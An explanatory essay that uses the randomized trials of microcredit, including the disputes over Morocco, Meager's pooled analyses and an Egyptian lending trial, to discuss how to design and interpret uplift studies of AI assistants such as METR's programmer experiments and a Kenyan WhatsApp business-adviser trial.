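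According to the introduction, the trials didn't support microcredit's harshest critics either. If microloans commonly trapped people in debt, average consumption should have fallen where lenders expanded. The researchers found no such widespread harm, even in Mexico, where borrowers paid around 100 percent interest a year. Some borrowers could still have lost badly, because this finding is about averages, and there were worrying signs in individual countries. In Bosnia, teenagers in households that received loans worked more. Applicants there also had more trouble repaying than the lender's regular clients, as the lender's staff had expected when they classed the applicants as too risky. In Mongolia, women with access to group loans started businesses that lost money while their working hours rose by more than a third, mainly among the less educated. The researchers thought profits might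 improve once the women had paid off their loans.

These cases raise some doubts about the argument from choice. The Center for Global Development commentary adopts David Roodman's idea that if development means having more options, microcredit is successful development, because it lets people borrow and invest in ways they couldn't before. Bédécarrats and colleagues reply that many people start tiny businesses because they can't find paid work, and that a woman who takes on a loss-making shop may find that other family members contribute less. Neither side has the data to settle this, because the trials recorded what people did with the loans but seldom what they thought of the result.

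The short phrase people usually quote from the introduction describes the estimates fairly, but it sounds more certain than they are. The introduction also states that the individual studies may lack strong evidence of transformative effects on the average borrower, but that "they also lack strong evidence against transformative effects". That follows from intervals as wide as Hyderabad's.

### The dispute over Morocco

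Bédécarrats and colleagues, who work for French development institutions, tried to reproduce the Moroccan results from the original data. Morocco matters because it is the only country where average profits rose. It also supplied six of the ten estimates that were significant at the 1 percent level, out of 298 estimates in all six papers.

Researchers often drop extreme values, a step called trimming, so that a few unusual households don't dominate an average. The Moroccan team dropped 27 households from the final survey, about 0.5 percent of the sample. When Bédécarrats and colleagues moved that cut-off by 0.2 percentage points, adding or removing about a dozen households, the results for sales, expenses, investment and profits changed radically. The dispute over Pitt and Khandker's estimate for Bangladesh had also centered on a few well-off households. Randomly assigning villages removes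 selection bias on average, but a few very large farms can still determine the result.

They found other problems in the data. The original calculation of farm assets left out tractors and reapers, the most valuable things the farmers owned, and including them raised the average from 1,377 dirhams to 5,111. In about a fifth of the households that interviewers supposedly visited twice, the members' ages and sexes differed so much between visits that the interviewers had probably seen two different families. Many interviewers did not speak Berber, the language of much of the area, and relied on whoever could translate, including local leaders.

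If interviewers sometimes went to the wrong house, that would also explain two mismatches between the survey and the lender's records. Of 435 households that the lender listed as clients, 195 told interviewers that they had never borrowed from it. The Moroccan team had explained such gaps by religious shame about paying interest. Shame could account for those 195 households, but not for another 152 that reported loans the lender had no record of making.

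The researchers who ran the Morocco trial published a rejoinder in 2019 that rejected most of these charges. Bédécarrats and colleagues replied that the errors they had documented remained, and the two sides have not agreed. If the critics are right, the one rise in average profits would disappear, and the trials' overall results would look less positive. The conclusion that microcredit did not transform lives would still hold, but with weaker support, because poor data can hide a real effect as easily as create a false one.

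### Other criticisms of the trials

Bédécarrats and colleagues also object to how the results changed between the papers and their public summaries. In *Where Credit is Due*, a short bulletin for policymakers, Angelucci, Banerjee and colleagues wrote that microcredit does not transform poverty but can give poor households more freedom in how they earn, spend and invest. Its table marked 16 of 48 results as significant, all at the loose 10 percent level. Bédécarrats and colleagues checked the 16 against the papers and found several that did not match. For example, the table showed household consumption falling in Ethiopia, although the Ethiopian survey had not measured consumption. The entry probably refers to the decline in food security, a related outcome, but a policymaker reading the table could not have known that.

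Bédécarrats and colleagues also complain that the trials found little that was new. Earlier researchers using other methods, including Bédécarrats and colleagues in their own study of a lender in Madagascar, had already reported that microcredit's effects were limited and varied from one group to another. Yet 17 of the 18 works cited in the introduction to the set were by people affiliated with J-PAL. The complaint is reasonable as a point about credit for the discovery, but it weakens their case that the trials mislead, because a broad conclusion is more likely to be right when researchers with different methods and data have also reached it.

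Health economists have also criticized the trials. By the time development economists borrowed the randomized trial from medicine, Britain's Medical Research Council was already advising researchers to combine it with other methods for studies of complicated interventions in whole communities. Medical researchers also run small feasibility studies first to find out how many people will take part. Such a study in Hyderabad might have shown that Spandana's forecast of 80 percent take-up was far too high, and the researchers could then have included more neighbourhoods. The health economists suspect that the trials underestimated the benefits of microcredit as a result. They also question whether it was ethical to withhold loans from some communities to test them, although Spandana could not have opened everywhere at once.

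Defenders accept part of this criticism. Banerjee and colleagues wrote that with hindsight they needed more neighbourhoods, and that failing to re-interview at least some of the families from their first survey was "a clear mistake". To guard against the charge of picking out favourable results, they reported the full shared list of outcomes and corrected for the number they tested. Their main defence is that five other teams, working with different lenders in different countries, found much the same thing. This agreement is good evidence that take-up is usually low, since each team measured it directly, but weaker evidence that borrowers gain little, because several imprecise studies can all miss a real effect. In its 2023 summary, J-PAL still says that microcredit did not transform the average borrower's life, but adds that researchers disagree about whether the pooled studies show a rise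 in profits.

### Costs that the trials did not count

Banerjee and colleagues' profit figures for Hyderabad leave out interest and the value of the owners' own time. Interest on a first loan came to about 100 rupees a month. Few additional households borrowed, so subtracting it would barely change the neighbourhood average, but it would matter to a woman whose shop earned nothing extra. Control households earned roughly 12 rupees for each hour of work outside their own businesses. At that rate, the extra three hours a week that couples worked in Spandana's neighbourhoods were worth about 165 rupees a month, almost half of the estimated rise in profit. A company that counts the hours its staff save with an AI assistant, but not the time they spend checking its answers, overstates the benefit in the same way.

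The trials measured effects on households but not lenders' costs, which include paying loan officers, holding weekly meetings and absorbing unpaid loans. Spandana covered these costs from interest and still made a profit, so even a small gain to its clients came at no cost to the taxpayer. Other lenders have relied on donors or governments, and a small gain may not justify that support. The money might have done more good as savings accounts, insurance or cash, but a trial that compares loans with no loans can't show whether it would have.

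## Who is being compared with whom?

Most of the microcredit trials did not strictly compare loans with no loans. A trial's result depends on how much its two groups differ in what they use, and on who is in them. Trials of AI assistants have the same problems, some of them worse, because an assistant is easier to get than a loan and harder to give up.

### What low take-up costs

In India, Mexico and Morocco, the offer of a loan raised the share of households that reported borrowing by only 8 or 9 percentage points. Low take-up doesn't bias the estimate of the offer's effect, but it makes that effect small, so researchers need a much larger trial to distinguish it from chance.

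Suppose a trial splits N people into two equal groups and measures an outcome such as monthly income. Call the standard deviation of that outcome σ. Luck alone will make the two averages differ, and the typical size of that chance difference is the standard error:

standard error = 2σ ÷ √N

To have an 80 percent chance of finding an effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, a trial needs the true effect to be about 2.8 standard errors. Suppose borrowing changes the outcome by τ for each person who borrows because of the offer, and the offer raises the share of people who borrow by p. The effect of the offer is then p × τ. Setting this equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for N gives

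N ≈ 31 × (σ ÷ τ)² ÷ p²

Suppose borrowing raises income by a fifth of a standard deviation, a respectable result for a social programme. If everyone does as assigned, a trial needs about 780 people to detect that effect. It needs about 3,100 if the offer raises the borrowing rate by 50 percentage points, and about 78,000 if the offer raises it by 10. The required sample size depends on the square of that increase, so an increase one-tenth as large requires a hundred times as many people.

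By the same formula, a trial with N people and a take-up difference of p carries about as much information on the effect of use as a trial of N × p² people who all did as assigned. The table applies this to the six trials and shows a range where lenders' records and households' reports disagree about borrowing.

| Country | People or households surveyed | Equivalent number with full compliance |
|---|---|---|
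| Bosnia | 995 | 965 |
| Ethiopia | 6,263 | 390 |
| India | 6,862 | 48 |
| Mexico | 16,560 | 105 to 200 |
| Mongolia | 964 | 240 |
| Morocco | 5,551 | 45 to 160 |

The Indian team surveyed almost seven times as many households as the Bosnian team surveyed applicants, but got only about a twentieth as much information about how a loan affects a borrower. The Bosnian estimate is more precise, though it covers only borderline applicants.

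The table makes the five trials that randomized communities look more precise than they were. Neighbours share the same market and the same floods, so the sixtieth household surveyed in a neighbourhood adds less information than the first. If 5 percent of the variation in income lies between neighbourhoods and the rest within them, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × 0.05, where m is the number of households surveyed in each neighbourhood. The Hyderabad trial surveyed about 66 per neighbourhood, which makes the factor 4.25, so its 6,862 households would count as about 1,600 independent ones. Surveying 200 in each neighbourhood would have tripled the cost of the fieldwork and raised that figure only to about 1,900. Gaining much more precision requires adding neighbourhoods, which means persuading a lender to open, or to hold off opening, in more places.

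A trial with low power can also overestimate an effect. If the true effect equals one standard error, an estimate has to be about twice the true effect to be statistically significant, so readers who look only at significant results will see effects that are too large.

Uplift studies are usually much smaller than the microcredit trials. With the median of 110 participants, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about half a standard deviation if everyone does as assigned. If a quarter of the AI group ignores the assistant and a quarter of the control group uses one, the difference in AI use between the groups (p) falls to 0.5, and the smallest effect the study can reliably detect doubles to more than one standard deviation.

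People also use an assistant to varying degrees, whereas a household either has a loan or doesn't. Suppose a company gives accounts to half its staff, 80 percent of them log in at least once, and the average time saved across everyone with an account is 4 minutes a day. Dividing by 0.8 gives 5 minutes per user. But if all of the saving came from the 20 percent of account holders who used the assistant every day, those people saved 20 minutes each.

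### Substitutes in the control group

Spandana's competitors supplied most of the microloans in Hyderabad's control neighbourhoods. Morduch points out that by the second survey, after Spandana had opened everywhere, 33.1 percent of households in each set of neighbourhoods had a microloan. Households that got access first owed more, an average of 6,344 rupees against 5,544. Credit was also common in other trials. Before the Mexican trial began, 10 percent of treatment households already had microcredit and 29 percent had a bank loan. In Bosnia the figures were 41 and 44 percent.

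These trials therefore measured the effect of adding microcredit to places that already had some. That is the right comparison for an official deciding whether to admit one more lender, but it understates the total effect of microcredit, whether good or bad, because the control group already experiences part of that effect.

Dividing by the difference in borrowing only partly fixes this. Suppose 13 of every 100 households borrow from the new lender, and 5 of them would otherwise have borrowed from a rival. The share with a microloan rises by 8 points, and the calculation assigns the whole effect to the 8 new borrowers. If the new loans are cheaper, the 5 who switched also gain, but the calculation counts their savings as gains to the other 8.

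Choosing what the control group should have is harder in trials of AI assistants. Some of the researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed restricted the control group to basic internet search or software without AI, while others gave it human experts or alternative programs. One interviewee noted that studies of Copilot, an AI coding assistant, compared it with editors that already had code autocomplete, which people once called AI. Uplift over web search is different from uplift over a human expert, and a reader who sees only the word "uplift" can't tell which one a study measured. The interviewees proposed that researchers state which tool or way of working the AI replaces, and agree on standard sets of tools for control groups in common settings such as academic research.

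In some studies, the purpose determines the right comparison group. The research organisation Active Site tested whether AI could help novices do laboratory work of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus from its genetic sequence. The worry was that AI would add to what a malicious amateur can already look up, so the relevant control was someone with the internet but no AI. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), randomly assigned 153 novices to an AI group or an internet-only group. Luca Righetti, who helped run it, describes it in a post for METR (2026). The trial lasted eight weeks and cost $1.9 million. The team found signs that AI helped with individual steps, but no significant effect on success at the three core tasks taken together. This result surprised most of the experts who had made forecasts.

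A trial of that size could miss effects that matter. If 10 percent of the internet group succeeded, the trial would have roughly a 70 percent chance of detecting a rise to 25 percent with AI, and a much smaller chance of detecting a rise to 15. The novices also used the AI unevenly. Righetti notes that 40 percent of participants never uploaded an image, although an assistant that can see a failed experiment may be better at diagnosing it. The result is better evidence of what novices did with AI in mid-2025 than of what a practised user could have done.

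Keeping a control group away from AI is difficult. One of the researchers interviewed contrasted uplift studies with drug trials, where a patient in the control group probably can't get the drug. A participant in an uplift study can open a chatbot in seconds, and search engines now place AI-written summaries above their results, so an "internet only" control group may still use AI unless someone prevents it.

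This kind of contamination makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose AI raises the success rate on a task from 20 percent to 40, and a quarter of the control group secretly uses it. The control group's success rate rises to 25 percent, so the trial finds an uplift of 15 points instead of 20. If the researchers know how many people in the control group used AI, they can divide 15 by the difference in use between the two groups, 0.75, and recover the 20.

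The interviewees suggested several ways to limit or detect cheating. Researchers can monitor what the control group uses, lend out laptops that block AI sites, or schedule the two groups at different times. They can also hold an "amnesty" after the study, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Several interviewees preferred to design incentives that make people want to comply. But rewarding people for doing the task well, which makes a study more realistic, also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

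Some researchers would remove the people who broke the rules from the data, which is risky. In the example above, suppose the rule-breakers were all people who would otherwise have failed. Without them, 20 of the 75 people left in the control group succeed, or 27 percent, and the measured uplift falls to 13 points. If the rule-breakers were instead the most resourceful people in the group, removing them would inflate the uplift. Either way, removing them brings back the selection bias that random assignment had removed. It is safer to keep everyone in their assigned group and use what they admit in the amnesty to work out the difference in use between the groups.

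Researchers also can't hide from people whether they have an assistant. Drug trials use placebos for this, but there is no convincing placebo for a conversation, just as there was none for a loan in Hyderabad. People who get the AI may try harder because they expect it to work, which exaggerates its measured effect. People who don't get it may become discouraged, which also exaggerates the effect, or may try harder to prove they can manage without it, which reduces it. Researchers can partly address this by keeping those who judge the results from knowing which group each person was in, as the biology trial did by blinding its investigators. Paskov and colleagues note that how to treat expectations depends on the question. Enthusiasm distorts a measure of what a model can do, but a company that buys an assistant also benefits from its staff's enthusiasm.

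### Established borrowers

Even a trial with full take-up and a sound control group measures effects only for the people in it. Four of the six microcredit trials randomized the order in which a lender entered new places. Spandana's main business was in the countryside, and the researchers could randomize only its arrival in a city. The borrowers they studied were "marginal", meaning that an expansion brought them in. The experiment left out long-standing clients in places that lenders had chosen first.

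Morduch argues that this left the largest questions open: whether Grameen and its imitators had improved their customers' lives on average, whether they had reduced poverty in whole regions, and whether countries without such a bank should start one. Readers took the trials to answer no, although Banerjee, Karlan and Zinman had written in their introduction that the studies have "nothing to say about impacts on inframarginal borrowers", the established customers.

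The gap between a trial's result and the average gain across all borrowers could be large. Suppose a lender has 1,000 established borrowers and an expansion adds 200 new ones, who each gain $2 a month. A trial of the expansion would measure that $2 gain regardless of how much the established borrowers benefit. If the established borrowers gain $20 a month each, the average over all 1,200 is $17, and if they gain nothing, it is about 33 cents.

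Wydick, an economist whom Morduch quotes, thinks the trials probably understate the average benefit because people who expect to gain a lot from a loan tend to borrow early. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak, since selection bias could also explain why early clients did well. Testing it in a trial would require withholding loans from a random selection of established customers, and few lenders would agree to turn away people who pay on time.

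The marginal borrowers are the right people to study when deciding whether to expand microcredit, and Morduch thinks its advocates should take the weak results for them seriously. He adds that results differ from one group of marginal borrowers to another. A later trial of village credit in China found strong gains in household income.

### Programmers who would not work without AI

The microcredit trials lacked established customers because of where the researchers could work. A trial of AI may lack established users because they refuse to take part. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, describe how this happened in METR's follow-up to its early-2025 trial.

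The second experiment began in August 2025 with 57 experienced open-source programmers, ten of them from the first trial. It used the same design, and the programmers submitted more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. The ten returning programmers took 18 percent less time when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 newcomers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so on these figures alone AI may have made no difference.

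METR doesn't trust the figures, mainly because some programmers and jobs were missing from the study. More programmers than before declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some jobs for the same reason. One, describing jobs that would take 20 hours by hand, said, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours." METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some people away, and it can't separate the effect of the pay cut from that of better tools spreading.

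A trial underestimates how useful AI is when people hold back the jobs where it would help most. Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours by hand. AI would save one hour on each of seven jobs and eight hours on each of the other three, or 31 of the 100 hours. If the programmer submits only the first seven, the trial finds a saving of 10 percent. Randomization can't correct this, because it only assigns the jobs that people submit.

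This reasoning assumes that programmers hold back the jobs where AI really helps, but the first trial showed that they misjudge how much it helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis posted on a discussion forum, offers some support for the assumption. It estimates that AI saved 6 percent of the time across the whole sample, 12 percent on jobs where programmers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and 5 percent on the others. The forecasts therefore carried some information, though a gap of 7 points is not large. When the reanalysis fills in the missing jobs and people with values chosen to lean high, the estimated saving rises to about 20 percent. That figure depends on the values chosen, since nobody has data on jobs that never entered the trial.

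Smaller problems affected the jobs that did enter the study. Programmers were less likely to finish a job if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those jobs. If they abandoned the slowest ones, the jobs that remain make working by hand look faster than it is. Some programmers ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they struggled to say how long each job took. Others wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, and some took on different kinds of jobs because they had agents. In a separate note, METR distinguishes AI's effect on the tasks people used to do, on the tasks they now choose, and on the value of their work, and shows that these three effects can differ substantially.

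METR calls its estimate a likely lower bound on the effect of AI on these programmers, and the evidence suggests that the error does run in that direction. METR also thinks the missing people and jobs were a minority, which limits the error. But the missing people probably include the most active users of AI, who are often the ones a company or government would most like to know about.

### Trials without a no-AI group

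METR listed six ways to go on measuring. The table sets what each would fix against what it would leave unsolved.

| Design | What it fixes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter experiments, perhaps with higher pay | More people accept work without AI | Gains or losses that take months to appear |
| The same set task for everyone | Nobody can hold back jobs | People who won't work without AI still decline, and a set task may not resemble their work |
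| Each programmer works with AI throughout, or without it throughout | Less reason to hold back particular jobs | More people decline, and the trial has less power |
| Records of how people use AI | Nobody gives up AI | No control group |
| Surveys | Nobody gives up AI | People misjudge how much AI helps |
| Tests of AI working alone | No need for participants | No measure of what a person gains |

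Assigning each programmer to a single condition would make the estimate much less precise. With 57 programmers and full compliance, a trial would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if it were at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Half of the participants would also have to give up AI completely, when many had refused to give it up for half of their work.

In February 2026, METR explored using transcripts to find an upper bound on the gain from AI. Amy Deng examined 5,305 transcripts of METR's own technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Transcripts show what people did with AI, but someone still has to estimate how long the same work would have taken by hand. The resulting estimate of the gain is likely to be too high, because people would never have done some of that work by hand.

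*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes making such estimates once for a fixed set of tasks, then paying engineers to do the tasks with each new model. One example is writing a basic program for running JavaScript code, which might take 80 hours without AI. Fifty tasks that each take about an hour with AI would cost around $10,000 per model, a small fraction of the cost of the biology trial. The cost is low because nobody has to work without AI. But any error in the estimates also distorts the result. If the 80 hours should have been 40, the apparent speedup is twice the real one. The method is better suited to comparing one model with the next, since an error in the estimates affects both alike.

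METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, later compared two models directly. Every participant had eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster, and was randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody had to give up AI, so the keenest users had no reason to avoid the study, and nobody could choose an easier task.

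The pilot measured how much a better assistant helps people who already have one, on one task, much as the Hyderabad trial measured the effect of one more lender. A company deciding whether to pay for an upgrade needs that figure. Estimating the total benefit of AI would require linking it to an older comparison with no AI, which works only if the people and tasks in both are alike.

Researchers can also compare organisations that adopt AI at different times. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, at 718 firms. It compares how work changed at firms that had adopted AI coding tools with how it changed over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted them. Coding productivity rose, but the gain did not fully carry through to the amount of software the firms produced. The comparison includes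 enthusiasts, since the keenest firms adopt first. It is sound only if early and late adopters would have changed in similar ways without the tools, and a firm may well adopt AI because it is already growing or has just hired better managers.

Random assignment could remove that doubt at little expense. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed observed that companies often release a new tool in stages anyway, because they can't give it to everybody at once. If they chose the order at random, the people still waiting would form a proper control group, and the trial would include the keen users because they were going to get the tool regardless. Four of the microcredit trials worked this way. The comparison lasts only as long as some people are still waiting, and the company would still have to ask them what they use in the meantime.

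## Who gains and who loses?

A trial's average effect can be close to zero because the tool does nothing or because it helps some people and hurts others. If an AI adviser raised profits by 15 percent in the stronger half of a town's shops and lowered them by 8 percent in the weaker half, the average would be a 3.5 percent gain.

A small trial would struggle to detect that average. If 600 shops take part, half of them with the adviser, and the standard deviation of profits across shops equals the average profit, the standard error is 2 × 100 ÷ √600, or about 8 percentage points. That is more than double the effect. If the shops are split into strong and weak halves of 300, each half has a standard error of about 11.5 points, so neither the gain of 15 nor the loss of 8 could be distinguished from chance. The gap between the halves is 23 points, but its standard error is about 16. In general,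 the gap between two equal halves of a sample has twice the standard error of the average effect, so detecting a gap as large as the average effect takes four times as many people.

An average of percentages also ignores how much each group earns. If each weak shop earns $30 a month and each strong one $150, the weak ones lose $2.40 and the strong ones gain $22.50. Total profit in the town rises by 11 percent, even though half the shopkeepers earn less. A finance ministry and a charity for the poorest traders could reach opposite decisions from the same trial.

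### Borrowing strength across seven trials

In *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions*, Meager (2019) pooled household data from seven microcredit trials, the six published in 2015 and an earlier one from the Philippines.

Reading the trials one at a time takes a noisy estimate from a single country at face value. Merging all the households into one sample assumes that a loan has the same effect in Mexico as in Mongolia. Meager used a hierarchical model, which is a compromise. It assumes that each country has its own true effect, and that these true effects scatter around a common average:

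estimate in a country = true effect there + sampling error (with standard error s)

true effect in a country = common average + country difference (with standard deviation σ)

The model works out the common average and σ together. If the countries' estimates differ by no more than sampling error would explain, σ comes out near zero and the model treats the countries as alike. If they differ by much more, it leaves each estimate largely as it was. In between, it pulls each country's estimate part of the way towards the common average, which statisticians call shrinkage. In the simplest version, the weight on the common average is

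weight = s² ÷ (s² + σ²)

Suppose the common average is a gain of $7 and σ is $10. If a trial reports a gain of $30 with a standard error of $20, the common average gets a weight of 400 ÷ 500, or 0.8, and the trial's revised estimate is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 30, which is $11.60. If the standard error were $5, the common average would get a weight of 0.2 and the revised estimate would be $25.40. The noisier a trial is, the more its estimate moves toward the common average.

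Meager estimated that access to microcredit raised a household's business profit by about $7 every two weeks, compared with a profit of $95 in the control groups, in dollars adjusted for local prices. The 95 percent interval ran from a loss of $3 to a gain of about $25, and Meager estimated a roughly 15 percent chance that the average effect was negative. Pooling the six trials did not show the significant gains in profit that Banerjee, Karlan and Zinman had guessed it would in their introduction to the trials.

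Pooling the trials also weakened the evidence for a fall in spending on temptation goods, which had looked firm country by country. A simple merged regression still finds a significant fall, but the hierarchical model, which allows for differences between countries, gives an interval that includes zero.

On average across the outcomes, about 60 percent of the variation between the countries' estimates was sampling noise, so the countries were more alike than their separate results suggested. The remaining differences still matter to anyone planning to lend in a new place. In Meager's model, access to credit at the next comparable site has a 25 percent chance of lowering average profit and a 25 percent chance of raising it by more than $11 every two weeks.

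Meager then looked for features of the loans that might explain why some countries did better. With eight candidate features and only seven trials, Meager could rank the features but not measure their effects. Results tended to be better where interest rates were lower, loans were smaller and lenders served men as well as women. In Bosnia and the Philippines, where researchers randomized individual applicants, more than 80 percent of those offered a loan took it, but the effects were not reliably larger. This is evidence against the idea that low take-up alone kept the measured gains small.

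### People who already had a business

Whether a household had run a business before the lender arrived made more difference. For households that had not, Meager found almost exactly zero effect on profit in every country. Yunus had hoped that loans would turn beggars into traders. If they did, it happened too rarely or too slowly for the trials to detect.

Households that already had a business gained more on average, but the effect varied widely between countries. In the trial in Hyderabad, India, their estimated gain was large and significant. In some other countries they gained almost nothing, and in others the estimated effect was large and negative. Someone who had read only the Hyderabad trial would have expected existing businesses to gain everywhere.

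The gain lasted in Hyderabad itself. *Can Microfinance Unlock a Poverty Trap for Some Entrepreneurs?* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2019, revised 2024) reports a 2012 follow-up survey of 5,744 households in the city. Spandana had opened in the control neighbourhoods two years after the others. In October 2010 the state's crackdown shut down microlending altogether, and almost every borrower defaulted. The survey therefore compared households that had about four years of past access with households that had about two, at a time when nobody could get a microloan.

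In the early neighbourhoods, households that already ran a business before Spandana came, whom the researchers call "gung-ho entrepreneurs", had 35 percent more business assets and about twice the revenue. Their profits were 28 percent higher, a difference of nearly 1,300 rupees a month. For all other households, the effects on assets, revenue and profit were not significant. The gains were broader than in the first survey, when nearly all the extra profit had gone to the top 5 percent of existing businesses. By 2012, business assets among the gung-ho entrepreneurs were higher from roughly the 30th to the 90th percentile.

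Banerjee, Breza and colleagues explain the pattern with a poverty trap. A tailor with hand tools earns a little more from each extra tool, up to a point. A powered machine would earn her far more, but it costs more than she can save or borrow, so her business stays small. A microloan can make up the difference, and once she owns the machine she no longer needs the lender. The trap exists only for people able to run the bigger business, so lending to anyone else just adds another small shop.

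The borrowing data support this account. Someone who could have bought the machine without a microloan would already have borrowed all she could from relatives and moneylenders, so a microloan should not lead her to borrow more from them. But existing entrepreneurs in the early neighbourhoods did borrow more from these sources for business, and at the two-year survey this effect was about 9,300 rupees larger for them than for other households.

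Existing owners don't seem to have done better only because their businesses had a head start. Spandana entered its neighbourhoods over 13 months, so the researchers could compare businesses that opened at the same time, some just before the lender reached their neighbourhood and some just after. Businesses that opened before it arrived gained, while those that opened after did worse than matched businesses in the control neighbourhoods, though the second result falls just short of statistical significance. This suggests that the lender's arrival drew in weaker entrepreneurs.

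The follow-up studied the same households in which researchers first saw the pattern, so it shows that the pattern lasted, not that it holds elsewhere. The mass default also complicates the result, because people who owed more when lending stopped kept more money. Banerjee, Breza and colleagues present evidence that this windfall doesn't explain the gains.

### Where harm could hide

In a second analysis, *Aggregating distributional treatment effects* (2022), Meager compared whole distributions of profit instead of averages. The method ranks households from lowest profit to highest, separately in places with new lending and in control places, and compares households at the same rank. The pooled effect was a precisely estimated zero from the 5th percentile to the 75th. In the upper tail it was large but uncertain, particularly for households with business experience.

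Part of the long flat stretch is unsurprising, since many households had no business and so no profit, and most households in the community trials never borrowed. The result also doesn't show which people benefited, because comparing ranks does not follow individuals. If a loan raises one trader's profit from $20 a month to $80 and lowers another's from $80 to $20, the distributions with and without loans are identical, and the effect at every rank is zero. Lacoste (2024), in *The Potential for Improved Implementation of Microfinance through AI-Driven Targeting*, therefore misreads the result in summarizing it as showing that only people in the top 25 percent benefited.

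Pooled analyses may understate harm because shrinkage pulls a large loss in one country towards the small gains found elsewhere. Including non-borrowers dilutes the harm further. In Hyderabad, the offer of loans added about 8 borrowers per 100 households. If a quarter of them had suffered badly, that would be 2 households in 100, too few to move the 5th percentile much.

Shrinkage reduces large estimated gains as well as large losses, and it hardly changes a loss that a trial has measured precisely. Meager also designed the second analysis to look for harm, because some of the trials had found losses at certain points in the distribution. Widespread losses would have pushed down the lower part of the pooled distribution, unless winners happened to take the places that losers had left. This is a good answer to the claim that microcredit commonly ruins communities, but not to the worry that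 it harms a minority of borrowers. To investigate that, researchers need a trial in which most people borrow and a way to tell likely losers from likely winners beforehand.

### Predicting winners and losers in Egypt

Bryan, Karlan and Osman (2021), in *Big Loans to Small Businesses*, ran such a trial with the Alexandria Business Association, a large Egyptian microlender. Loan officers suggested established clients who might do well with a much bigger loan. The researchers randomly assigned 1,004 of them to be offered a loan either two or four times the size of their last one. About 80 percent took the loans. The fourfold loans were between 2.5 and 15 times as large as those in the seven microcredit trials.

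Before assigning anyone, the researchers asked each borrower to respond to 50 statements about personality and attitudes, and tested memory, reasoning and attitudes to risk. They then used machine learning to predict how much each borrower would gain from the larger loan. To guard against chance patterns, they trained the model on one part of the sample and checked its predictions on the rest.

Average monthly profit rose by 9 percent with the larger loans, with a standard error of 7, so the increase could be due to chance. Among the quarter of borrowers with the highest predicted gains, profit rose by 55 percent of the control group's average. Among the quarter with the lowest predicted gains, it fell by 52 percent of that average. The standard errors are 21 and 23 points, so the gain could be anywhere from about 14 to 96 percent, and the loss from about 7 to 97 percent.

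Every borrower eventually repaid in full, including those whose profits had collapsed, so the repayment records didn't show the losses. The lender's usual information, such as age, schooling and past profits, did not significantly predict who gained. Loan officers tended to misjudge borrowers, expecting a larger loan to make default more likely for nearly half of the top performers but only 22 percent of the poor performers.

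With smaller loans, the poor performers had earned more than the top ones. Bryan and colleagues think they were over-optimists, who do well from taking risks with a little money and badly from taking bigger risks with a lot. Poor performers agreed more often with statements such as "in life, failure is not an option" and "I tend to act first and worry about consequences later". Bryan and colleagues call this attitude "gung-ho", but Banerjee, Breza and colleagues use the same word for the people who gained most in Hyderabad. The Hyderabad paper measured whether people had started a business early, which is not the same as being reckless, but the conflict is still a reason not to turn either finding into a rule about personality. The over-optimism explanation also rests on correlations, and if a lender used such questions to screen applicants, they would soon learn the right answers.

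### A business adviser on WhatsApp

The closest AI counterpart to these studies is a trial in Kenya. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 small-business owners through Facebook advertisements. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. The businesses included fast-food stalls, poultry farms and shops that sell computer time, and their monthly profits ranged from about $15 to more than $300.

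A random half of the owners got a business adviser on WhatsApp that ran on GPT-4. The researchers instructed it to consider the circumstances of small Kenyan firms and to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other half got a standard guide to running a small business. Earlier research had found that people rarely read such guides and that handing them out has no effect on its own. Because the control group also received something, both groups had the same reason to tell interviewers that business was going well.

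The researchers surveyed everyone three times before the trial and four times in the two months after it began, and 97 percent completed all four later surveys. They combined revenue and profit into one index. Before the trial, they registered a plan to compare owners whose businesses started above the median with owners whose businesses started below it.

| Group | Effect of the AI adviser (standard deviations) | 95 percent interval | Roughly, in revenue or profit |
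|---|---|---|---|
| All owners | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 | 3 to 4 percent higher |
| Weak performers | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | 8 to 10 percent lower |
| Strong performers | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 | 15 percent higher |
| Gap between strong and weak | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 | |

The average effect is too small to distinguish from zero in this trial. By the same arithmetic as for the imaginary shops, a trial would need about ten times as many owners to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Struggling businesses often recover and booming ones often decline, but that happens in the control group too, so it can't explain the gap.

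The evidence that strong performers gained is weaker than the evidence that weak performers lost, though people usually quote the gain first. The confidence interval for the gain includes zero, and Otis and colleagues call it weak evidence. The loss is smaller, but the trial measured it more precisely because weak performers' results varied less. About a third of the owners already used ChatGPT at least once a week before the trial. If some in the control group kept using it, the trial understates both effects.

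The weak performers used the adviser about as much as the strong ones. Owners in both groups who used it for business asked about one question a week, and the researchers found no significant difference in the number, length or quality of the questions. Usage alone therefore could not have distinguished the owners who were gaining from those who were losing. The weak performers also kept asking while their businesses suffered, which is one more reason to distrust continued demand as proof of benefit.

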